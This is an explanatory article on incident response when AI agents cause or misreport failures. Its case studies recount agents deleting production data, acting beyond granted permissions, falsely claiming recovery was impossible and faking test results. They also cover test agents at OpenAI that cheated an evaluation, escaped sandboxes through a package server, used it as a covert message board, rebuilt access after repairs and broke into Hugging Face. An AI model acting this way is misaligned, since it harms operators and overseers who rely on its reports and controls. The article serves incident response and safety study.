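# Incident response planning for failures that AI agents cause or conceal

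## Incident response, disaster recovery and what AI agents change

Incident response is the organised work of detecting problems in a computer system, stopping the damage, repairing it and learning from it. Disaster recovery is the work of restoring systems and data after a serious failure. Both are decades old and were developed to deal with machines that break and people who attack them. Organisations now also give AI agents (AI models that can use tools to take actions as well as produce text) access to code, databases and infrastructure. An agent with that access can cause an outage, and it can also write a false account of the outage that people may act on before anyone checks it.

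### How a response runs

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes incident response guidance for organisations of any size or sector. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), defines an incident as an occurrence that jeopardises information or an information system "without lawful authority", or that violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law or a security or acceptable use policy. All seven of its examples begin with an attacker. An agent that wipes a database using credentials its operator gave it fits the definition less well, because it was authorised to access the database. The event probably still counts as a policy violation, but only if the organisation has a policy that covers what the agent did.

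The work itself has a settled order. Suppose an intruder steals an employee's password and starts copying files.

- **Preparation** happens long before: the organisation assigns roles, keeps logs, and makes and tests backups.
- **Detection** means that monitoring picks up the odd traffic and someone declares an incident.
- **Containment** stops the spread, here by disabling the account and isolating the machine.
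- **Eradication** removes whatever would let the intruder back in, such as malware or an unpatched weakness.
- **Recovery** restores systems from clean backups and confirms that they work normally.
- **Review** asks what went wrong and changes the plan.

NIST's 2012 edition drew these phases as a circle. Nelson and colleagues replaced it with six broader functions. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Lessons from all six can lead to improvements at any time. They made the change because recovery now often takes weeks or months, which is too long to wait before applying a lesson, whereas in 2012 most incidents were narrow and over within a day or two. They leave organisations free to use whichever model suits them, and the older phase names are still easier to use.

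### Disaster recovery and its two objectives

NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (Swanson, Bowen and colleagues, 2010) uses "disaster recovery plan" narrowly, for moving systems to another site after a major and usually physical disruption, such as the loss of a building. A separate "cyber incident response plan" covers attacks. Neither plan fits an agent that deletes a production database, because there was no attack and the systems don't need to move. A third document, the contingency plan for the individual system, would cover it. Swanson and colleagues acknowledge that organisations define these plans differently. In common usage, a disaster recovery plan is the written arrangements for restoring systems and data after a serious failure, wherever the systems run. Under this broader definition, incident responders first contain the damage and then, if it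 is bad enough, start the disaster recovery plan.

A disaster recovery plan sets two limits. The recovery time objective is the longest system outage the plan allows, and the recovery point objective is the longest period for which it allows data to be lost. Swanson and colleagues add a third limit, the longest interruption the business process itself can tolerate. The recovery time objective must normally be shorter than this, because staff still have to re-enter or reprocess lost work once the system is back.

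Suppose a shop copies its order database at midnight, 6:00, noon and 18:00. It has a recovery point objective of six hours (the most order data it accepts losing) and a recovery time objective of two hours (the longest it accepts being down). If an agent deletes the orders at 16:00 and staff restore the noon copy by 17:30, the shop loses four hours of orders and ninety minutes of trading, both within the limits. But if the agent starts corrupting orders at 10:00 while reporting that all is well, and nobody notices until 16:00, the noon copy is damaged too. The last good copy is from 6:00, so the shop loses ten hours of orders, and staff must also work out when the damage began within the same two hours. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to check backups for corruption before using them, but a check for damaged files will not find a wrong order that is correctly formatted.

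### Four assumptions that agents weaken

Responders reproduce a fault to understand it, then try to reproduce it again after the repair to check that the repair worked. Microsoft argues on its security blog that AI undermines this practice, because the same prompt can produce a harmful output today and a different one tomorrow. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article by Deloitte consultants, concludes that investigators mostly have to reconstruct events from logs, since running the system again may show nothing. One clean rerun is also very weak evidence that a repair worked. If a fault appears in one run out of twenty and the repair did nothing, there is still about an 8% chance that fifty runs in a row will be clean. The difference from ordinary software is large but one of degree, because ordinary software also has timing-dependent faults that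 come and go.

A failed disk returns an error code, but an AI agent can also describe what it was doing and whether the data are recoverable. That description is often the first thing its user reads, and it can be wrong. In 2025, an agent built by the software company Replit deleted a customer's database and wrongly stated that a rollback could not restore it. Investigators cannot simply rely on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it acts or answers, to check such a description, because both are outputs of the component under investigation. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) value the chain of thought as evidence but warn that it does not always match the process that produced the action.

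Logs also become somewhat less trustworthy as evidence, for a related reason. NIST's guidance already accounts for intruders who tamper with records, and Nelson and colleagues want investigators to preserve the integrity and provenance of incident data. But an agent may have write access to its own logs as part of its normal job, so it could falsify the transcript, which is the record of a single run. Even an unaltered transcript mixes events recorded by other systems with the agent's own claims. For example, the database server's entry for a deletion at 16:02 can appear right next to the agent's statement that it made a backup first.

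The last assumption is that a fault stays the same while people repair it, as an ordinary software bug does. An agent still working on its task may try a second command when someone blocks the first. This requires no malice, because developers trained it to reach the goal. Repairs to the model itself can also conceal a fault. One example involves reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success instead of doing the work. Ezell and colleagues cite a finding by Baker and colleagues (2025) that strong training pressure against reasoning about reward hacking can lead models to hide the misbehaviour. Developers who repair an agent that way may lose the warning sign without removing the fault.

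### Cause, source of false information, responder

An agent can play three parts in an incident, and a plan has to deal with each of them separately.

An AI agent can itself cause an incident. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 487 agent-related events disclosed between 2022 and 2026. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm. The registry counts only events that became public, so it is weak evidence of how often agents fail. Attackers are only part of the problem, since 92 of the registry's records are safety failures with no adversary. InjecAgent, a test set for agent security, doesn't cover such failures because all 1,054 of its cases start with an attacker.

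An AI agent can give responders false information, even in an incident it did not cause. A monitoring agent that reports a healthy service during a power failure delays everyone who relies on it. The harm comes from the decisions people make based on what the agent reports. For example, a responder who reads a false report that the backup is intact may overwrite the only other copy.

An AI agent can also respond to incidents. Microsoft uses AI in its own response work, for instance to spot anomalous outputs and condense long incident discussions. *AIR* (2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named registry, builds detection, containment, recovery and eradication into agents themselves. Its experiments covered a coding agent, an embodied agent and an agent that operates a computer. Eradication counted as a success if the system wrote a rule that prevented the same incident in later runs.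 The paper reports robust results for the coding agent, with people judging by hand whether each response had worked. For some tasks they had nothing to judge because the damage was irreversible. Meghnagi and colleagues warn that a leading model's safety guardrails may make it refuse to analyse an attacker's prompts, so they advise arranging access to an alternative model beforehand.

An agent that causes an incident can easily become the responder to it. A user sees that something is broken and asks the agent that was working on it to fix it, and the agent then relies on its own account of the damage to make the repair. A plan should therefore keep an agent from responding to any incident it may have caused, at least until someone has established the state of the system without relying on that agent's account.

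### Error, misreport and deliberate concealment

Suppose an operator asks an agent to remove customer records more than seven years old, and it removes some current ones as well.

If the agent's closing message gives the true number and dates of the deleted records, the deletion is an honest error. To classify it this way, responders need the instruction, a record of the action, and a report from the agent that agrees with both the record and the state of the database. "Honest" here means only that the report matches the facts, and implies nothing about the agent's inner life.

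If the message states that only old records are gone, it is a misreport, which is a false statement by an agent about what it did or about the state of a system, whatever the reason. The evidence is the message's exact wording plus an independent check, which tests the system's actual state without going through the agent. Because databases change, the check also has to show that the statement was false when the agent made it, but it does not have to show why. Ezell and colleagues describe several ordinary ways a false report can arise. A tool may not show the agent all of its logs, or the scaffolding (the code that links the model to its tools) may fail to pass on an error message. The agent's summary is then wrong even though it accurately reflects the information the agent received.

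A finding of deliberate concealment needs evidence that the agent aimed to mislead a person or an automated check. This evidence might be reasoning text that contains a plan to hide the deletion, an action that serves only to hide it, such as removing the log entry, or a pattern across repeated runs in which the agent's false account depends on signs that someone will check. None of these is conclusive alone. Because the chain of thought can be unfaithful, innocent-looking reasoning does not rule out concealment, and incriminating reasoning needs support from the agent's actions.

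One can apply the label without deciding whether a model has intentions in the way a person does. Ezell and colleagues similarly use the term "cognitive errors" for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming a human-like mind. Their category is too broad here because it includes both an agent that overlooks an input and one that tries to manipulate a user. Responders have the narrower task of judging whether an aim to mislead explains the evidence better than a missing input or a bad summary does, and often they will not be able to tell. "Concealed failure" is a useful term for those cases. It covers any failure that people cannot readily see because an AI system misreported it, omitted it or altered the evidence, with or without intent.

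At first, these failures all look alike. Data are missing, and the agent's message is either wrong or unverified. Telling the failures apart takes transcripts, reruns and time, and Microsoft warns that an investigation of an AI incident may narrow down the contributing factors without ever isolating one defect. A plan whose first step depends on the diagnosis would therefore stall. Mistaking a concealed failure for an honest slip is also worse than the reverse, because the agent keeps running with its access and its account becomes the basis for the repair. The reverse mistake loses some hours of the agent's work and requires some checking. The first steps (halting the agent, withdrawing its access, preserving the records and testing the system independently) should therefore be the same in either case. The diagnosis matters later, when people decide what to repair and whether the agent may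 return to work.

### How much existing practice already covers

An experienced responder could fairly object that little of this is new. Software has always had intermittent faults, and dishonest employees have always held valid credentials, lied, deleted logs and changed tactics when blocked. Most people writing about AI incidents take a similar view. Microsoft holds that the established principles transfer directly, including one person clearly in command, containment before investigation, and no penalty for raising an alarm early. In a later post, Microsoft (2026) extends its existing investigative methods to agents by asking how each is configured, what data it may reach and whether it used that permission as expected. Meghnagi and colleagues want organisations to extend their programmes over about ninety days rather than rebuild them.

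The objection is right about the order of work and the lines of authority, but it is weaker on readiness. Meghnagi and colleagues cite Deloitte figures in which 74% of organisations expect to make at least moderate use of agents by 2027, while 21% claim a mature model for governing them. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds no standard for reporting security incidents that involve agents. NIST's incident guidance covers insiders only in scattered remarks about monitoring staff activity, telling human resources about malicious conduct, and considering the risk of insiders at service providers.

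The insider comparison is still the best single guide to handling an agent that may have given a false account. Like an employee, an agent works from inside with legitimate access, so the same precautions apply: narrow permissions, separation of duties, records that the suspect cannot edit, and corroboration of whatever the suspect says. But much insider practice depends on facts about people. Contracts and the threat of dismissal or prosecution deter employees but would not obviously deter an agent. Stopping one session of an agent, unlike suspending an employee, leaves every other session of the same model running, possibly with the same flaw. An employee can answer questions from memory, but a fresh session of a model can only reconstruct an explanation from whatever record someone supplies. Insider investigators also look for a motive. With an agent, that search can lead them to try to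 correct the model's supposed aims when the fault was, for example, an error message that never reached it.

Agents are easier to investigate than people in one respect, because investigators can put an agent back in roughly the same situation many times. To do this, they need the developer and the operator to have kept what Ezell and colleagues ask them to keep: the exact model version and settings, the complete inputs, the scaffolding code and the state of the tools. The reruns may never reproduce the original event, but they can show how often the behaviour occurs and which changes to the inputs make it stop.

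## How deployed agents have caused and misreported failures

Public accounts of the four best-known failures of deployed agents come from news reports, company statements and posts by the people affected, rather than from the reruns an investigator would want. They conflict in places, and some of the most quoted lines come from the agents themselves. Replit is the only one of the four cases with good evidence that an agent misreported a failure it had caused. At Meta, an agent's wrong advice led to the failure. At PocketOS and Amazon, agents did damage, but nobody has shown that they misreported it.

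### Replit: a deleted database and a false claim about recovery

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry, was building an app by telling Replit's agent what he wanted in plain English. The agent could change live data because, according to SaaStr, the development and live versions of the app shared one database. Lemkin had not expected that. A Replit spokesperson says in The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) that developers at the time had to separate the two by hand.

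Lemkin had ordered a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the software. The agent deleted the database anyway, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible", Fortune reported. Other details are less well supported. The claim that the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters comes from SaaStr, and the explanation that it "panicked" when database queries came back empty comes from the agent itself.

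Lemkin discovered the deletion after a batch job failed and he pressed the agent to explain why, according to his posts in California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. The agent admitted the deletion, called it a catastrophic failure, and said it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback would not work. The claim about the rollback was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

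That statement is a clear misreport but weak evidence of concealment. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and a model without that information can easily produce a confident wrong answer. The Stack points out that Replit's public quick-start guide described rollback as including database changes, so a few minutes' reading would have exposed the error. Lemkin told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged the agent.

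TechSpot reports that the agent invented data and gave false unit-test results before the deletion, and Gizmodo reports that it was fabricating material by about the fourth day, several days before the deletion. These early fabrications could not have been meant to hide the deletion, yet some press accounts describe a cover-up. One headline listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* says the agent invented 4,000 users and lied "to cover its tracks". The agent may have been hiding bugs, as TechSpot says, or producing whatever looked like a working app. The best evidence for deliberate concealment is Lemkin's statement that the agent "hid and lied about" the deletion, which rests on his own screenshots of the conversation.

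The AI Incident Database reports that the false claim about rollback delayed recovery, which is plausible. It also reports significant data loss, which is hard to reconcile with SaaStr's description of a successful recovery. Lost time is the harm that both accounts support.

### PocketOS: a confession that was mostly accurate

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the company lost its production database in nine seconds on 24 April 2026. Crane was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system. When some credentials did not match, the agent looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database at Railway, the company's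 cloud host. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it turned out to work for everything in the account.

Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main facts. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the token had the broadest possible scope and that Railway's API carried out the deletion at once, while the same deletion through the dashboard had a 48-hour delay. The two sides disagree about who was at fault for the token's scope. Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but admits that the token creation process did not make that option obvious.

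They also describe the loss differently, mainly because they wrote at different times. Crane posted about thirty hours after the deletion, when he believed the backups had gone with the volume and had restored a three-month-old copy. That Saturday, people were arriving to collect cars from his customers, who had no record of them, so he spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, but that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The common summary, that an agent destroyed a database and all its backups, is therefore wrong about the outcome. PocketOS still went more than a day without three months of its data.

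The agent does not seem to have misreported any of this. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, that it had not checked, and that nobody had asked it to delete anything. Crane presents this as "the agent on the record, in writing", which gives it too much weight. Railway's account supports what the agent said it did, and a transcript could show whether it failed to check. But the model composed the explanation "I guessed" after the event, in answer to a question that assumed fault, and no log can confirm it. The confession also shows that an agent can overstate its fault. The agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, but the rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in git, a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command.

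Railway's interface misled Crane about recovery, as did the company's inability to tell him for thirty hours whether recovery was possible. Another customer had lost a volume eleven days earlier. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. If Railway's off-site copies included that volume, the employee was wrong too.

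### Kiro at Amazon: can a permission fault and a decision both be causes?

In mid-December 2025, a system at Amazon Web Services went down for 13 hours after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to it and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". This account comes from four unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. They also said that Kiro had the same permissions as the engineer running it, and that the engineer did not need a second person's approval. The incident became public through them in February 2026. Nobody has reported what Kiro wrote afterwards, so there is no basis for saying that it misreported the failure.

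Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the disruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon called the interruption brief but did not say how long it lasted or whether Kiro had deleted the environment. It denied that a second AI-related outage had affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

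If the newspaper's sources are right, the outage required both the permission fault and the AI's actions, which Amazon treats as competing explanations in its reply. Correct permissions would have blocked Kiro's deletion, and a more modest repair would probably have kept the service up even with the excessive permissions.

Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. The first claim is true, since a person with that role could have deleted the environment, but it shows only that the permissions were dangerous. The agent's choice may still have mattered. An ordinary script deletes an environment only if someone wrote that instruction into it, whereas Kiro, according to the sources, chose deletion as its own solution to a problem. To show that this was a coincidence, Amazon would need some evidence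 that an engineer working without Kiro would have made the same choice, and it gave none in its statements. Amazon said it had seen no sign that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but even if that is true on average, it does not settle what caused this outage.

Amazon introduced safeguards such as mandatory peer review only after the outage. The Decoder finds this awkward for Amazon, but the argument is weak because a sensible company would also tighten its controls after a purely human error. A stronger objection to blaming a "misconfigured role" is that a review that stops there will fix that role but leave the agent free to choose deletion wherever else its permissions allow it. The PocketOS case has the same structure, with an overpowered token, a host that deleted immediately and an agent that decided to delete. Permissions are usually the first thing to repair, since limits on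 them hold whatever the agent decides, but investigators still need to explain why the agent chose to delete.

### Meta: bad advice that a person carried out

In March 2026, an AI agent at Meta led to a security incident by giving wrong advice, without touching the system that failed. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an engineer asked the internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent was supposed to show its answer to the engineer, but instead posted it on the forum without approval. An employee followed the advice, and for almost two hours employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as SEV1, its second-highest severity level.

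The basic sequence of events is well supported. Futurism cites internal communications and an incident report, and Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton confirmed much of it while defending the company. Clayton said nobody mishandled user data, and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that Meta found no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. Both assurances come only from Meta. It is unclear whether the first engineer had meant to post the answer anyway.

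Clayton argued that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the employee who followed the advice should have checked it. The criticism of the employee is fair, and a disclaimer did mark the reply as automated. The claim about the agent is not quite right, because posting to the forum was itself an action, and it put unreviewed advice in front of someone who could act on it. As at Amazon, the incident required both a human error and an error by the agent. The advice would count as a misreport if, for example, it misdescribed who currently had access to the data, but Meta has not made the wording public.

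Amazon had a similar case that same month. It says one outage on its retail site involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, but that the cause was "unrelated to AI", for much the same reason it gave about Kiro. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a staff meeting to discuss it. The edit might have corrected a mistake, but an organisation's account of its own agent's failure needs outside corroboration too.

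### The wider record

Four cases cannot show how often agents cause or misreport failures. The largest attempt to look inside AI companies is the Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR Published it after gaining access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the incidents in the Frontier Risk Report came from public documents such as system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with a model), private reports by the companies, and cheating in METR's own tests.

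METR rated each incident on two scales. Overreach measures how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Deceptiveness measures what the agent did to avoid detection or conceal evidence, including lying to users, erasing records, and choosing methods less likely to be detected. METR's summary does not give the number of incidents that involved concealment, which would depend on where one drew the line on the deceptiveness scale.

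The collection can't be used to calculate a rate either, because companies chose which incidents to publish or share with METR, and nobody counted the uneventful runs. METR knows how many runs it made in its own tests, and it reports what share of apparently successful runs on its longest tasks involved cheating. That share comes from hard test problems, so it can't be assumed to apply to an agent that maintains a company's database. METR concludes that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish the task or appear to finish it. This makes a false claim of success more worrying than an elaborate plot for someone planning a response. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

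Counts of public reports also leave out misreports that nobody discovers. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security software company Cyera, describes 188 cases in which agents did damage without any attacker. According to RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, Cyera went through 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, found 344 that concerned companies, and recorded real damage in 137. Deleted data accounted for 65 of these, nearly half. Deletions are probably overrepresented because they are easy to notice and newsworthy.

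In the second half of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and agents also caused several ordinary deletions. In two of the deletions, the agent reported the damage itself. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5 mistook a production database for a test one in July, destroyed it and said so. Backups restored only part of the data. In November, Claude accidentally deleted a syllabus and a set of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and left him a note. In it, Claude admitted the deletion, listed what was missing, stated that the files "are not restored", and asked whether Baude could restore them or it should try again. Baude recovered them through Dropbox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages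 accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Abdelwahab writes that an agent that makes a mistake tends to keep going, but in this case Claude stopped and asked. Both reports gave the responder an accurate starting point, though neither undid the deletion.

In a third case, nobody has established that an agent was involved. In October the Swedish production company Mastiff lost the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge*. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to the server had deleted it. TV4, the broadcaster, investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that TV4's programme director did not rule AI out. As with Kiro, both explanations could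 be true if a person gave the agent access it should not have had. The backup also failed, and TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

In mid-November, large outages hit Microsoft's email service, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines and others. No one has shown that an AI agent caused any of them. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on 18 November that Microsoft blamed two software bugs and that the FAA's trouble began with a router. The cause of an outage on an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) was still unspecified. US officials ruled out cyberattacks for the other outages and had no indication of one at the NSA. They linked AI to the outages only indirectly, explaining that models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities and that companies are breaking things as they rush to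 patch them. Those rushed patches plausibly contributed to the outages, but that would not be a case of an agent failing or misreporting.

### What the responder is misled about

Agents' false statements harm incident response in different ways, and the simplest way to sort them is by what they mislead the responder about.

| Misled about | Example | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| The action: what the agent did | Replit's agent did not disclose the deletion until Lemkin pressed it, by his account | Nobody starts a response |
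| The result: whether the work succeeded | The same agent said that unit tests had passed | People put faulty work into use |
| The system's state: what it contains or how it is set up | The same agent filled the app with invented data | People make decisions from a false picture |
| The options for recovery: what people can still restore | The same agent said that rollback was impossible | People abandon or overwrite a usable copy |

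All the examples come from the Replit case because it is the only one of the four with clear misreports. Meta's forum post may belong in the third row, depending on its contents. The categories also work for false information that didn't come from an agent, such as Crane's mistaken belief that his backups were gone, which belongs in the fourth row.

The categories apply to single statements, since one message can mix true and false ones. Replit's agent truthfully told Lemkin that it had deleted the database, but falsely told him that nobody could restore it. The admission probably made the false claim more convincing, because people tend to believe someone who has just confessed to something serious. Responders should therefore check each statement separately, starting with any claim about recovery. Correcting a false belief about what the agent did can often wait an hour, but someone who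 wrongly believes that no good copy exists may overwrite that copy while rebuilding.

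## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, from first signs to shutdown

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing inside its own research systems reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August that gives times, often to the minute, for what the agents did and how its staff responded. Hugging Face had already published its own account. Together, the two accounts show who knew what on which day in far more detail than the public record of the Replit or Kiro cases.

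Most of the agents involved were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws by itself. They ran in isolated virtual computers called sandboxes, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The sandboxes could connect to Artifactory, a server OpenAI ran so agents could install software packages. The agents used it to exchange messages, reach the internet and eventually attack OpenAI's systems. OpenAI concludes that the agents were trying to cheat on the test by finding its answers. It also concludes that an unreleased research model did most of the damage and that GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

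### May: notes on a package server

On 8 May an agent in a training run got a spreadsheet task that depended on Google Drive files it couldn't open. It tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but the attempt left a file on the server. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, posted a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. OpenAI had given the agents shared Artifactory credentials, so they could use the server without breaking in, and their notes were probably hard to tell from ordinary use.

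By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with tips from the board. Around the same time, an internal OpenAI team saw instances of unauthorized internet access and an agent using the board. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told, and it describes no decision that followed.

That silence may have done harm. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) draws on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. According to his timeline, OpenAI began training a "highly persistent" experimental model on 11 June, sixteen days after the first successful internet access, and that model could read the notes earlier agents had left. It appears to be the one that later led the intrusion. OpenAI confirms that the model behind the intrusion trained while the board and the route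 to the internet were open, and that some of its training runs rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. Closing the board in May would not have fixed those rewards, but it would have left the model less to learn from.

### 27 June: an alert, and a decision to continue

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another flaw to make themselves administrators of Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic check of which services on a network accept connections. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to get into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

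They had identified the source correctly but apparently did not know that the agents had administrator access, since OpenAI first mentions responders finding it on 5 July. Their reasons are not public. Plausibly, once they had traced the sweep to ExploitGym, they took it for the hacking that a hacking test is supposed to produce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI published none of its employees' reasoning, and readers need that reasoning most for this decision.

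The alert also weakens OpenAI's explanation of what happened next. OpenAI says the board's existence was "not apparent" on 5 July to the leaders responsible for detection and response, but the company's incident responders had identified the board eight days earlier. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, mentions the team that saw the board in May but not the June alert.

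### 4 to 8 July: a fast repair of the wrong thing

The run continued, and late on 4 July the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory and took it down. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July (all times are UTC). This time they found a user account, repositories and command-running plugins that nobody had authorised, and concluded that someone or something had taken administrator control of the server. They took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July. OpenAI also blocked the vulnerable paths, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

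This was a quick and competent response to a compromised server, but it treated the agents as a software fault that would stay fixed and left them with the same kind of task and a connection to the same service. The rebuild also erased the message board. Willison writes in his timeline that OpenAI deleted the messages, which sounds deliberate, while OpenAI describes the erasure in its summary as a side effect. OpenAI's account fits better with leaders not knowing about the board.

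Another sign came before the restart, at 12:56 on 6 July, when three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed. OpenAI does not say who made them. If agents did, they were testing the repair within twelve hours, and more persistent attempts were likely once the evaluations resumed. An attempt succeeded at 00:06 on 8 July, just under 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. By that afternoon the agents had set up a new message board using a method the repair had not covered.

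### 9 to 16 July: Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion

On 10 July an agent found fourteen working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. Early on 11 July, agents combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's data processing to read secrets from a production server, and that afternoon they ran their own commands there. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, report that a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

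OpenAI was unaware of this at the time. It already used automated monitors to read the chain of thought in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company uses a language model to sort security signals from daily noise, and that correlating those signals exposed the compromise. Hugging Face published a longer technical timeline on 27 July. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the Italian IT company noze, says that several security tools produced signals, but the alerts were not given the severity they deserved and the signals were not connected while the attack was running. Both accounts can be true if the correlation came late.

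It is unclear how late Hugging Face detected the attack. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, after the security team cut network access, so by that account detection was around Saturday 11 July. But Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which better fits Monday. Saturday was the busiest day of the attack, with 7,677 of roughly 17,600 actions. Either way, the weekend seems to have mattered, because one of the company's improvements was to make sure a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

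MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agents changed routes and rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed a path. Closing one route at a time would therefore not have been enough. Hugging Face cut network access, closed the flaws in its data processing, rebuilt the compromised machines, tightened the rules on what its clusters would run, and revoked and replaced the affected credentials.

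Replacing credentials depends on knowing which ones the attacker took. The agents had encoded much of what they stole, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets. Responders who stopped there could have left the other three quarters valid. Hugging Face first tried to decode the rest with commercial language models, but they refused to read attack material, as Deloitte's consultants had warned such models might. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

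The agents did limited harm compared with the access they gained. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a related test called CyberGym. Most of the agents' actions failed, and Fortune quotes Hugging Face's Adrien Carreira saying that the agent made every destructive cloud request in a mode that only simulates the result.

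### 16 to 20 July: two companies investigate one incident

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI system had carried it out but not which model the system used. It had already reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have suspected its own agents.

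OpenAI's next alert came at 12:03 on Sunday 19 July, when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory. Responders traced this to ExploitGym and began stopping the active runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took full control of the machine hosting Artifactory. Agents in a separate run also regained administrator access using key material that earlier agents had left behind. At 17:34, an agent solved an assigned hacking challenge in the intended way.

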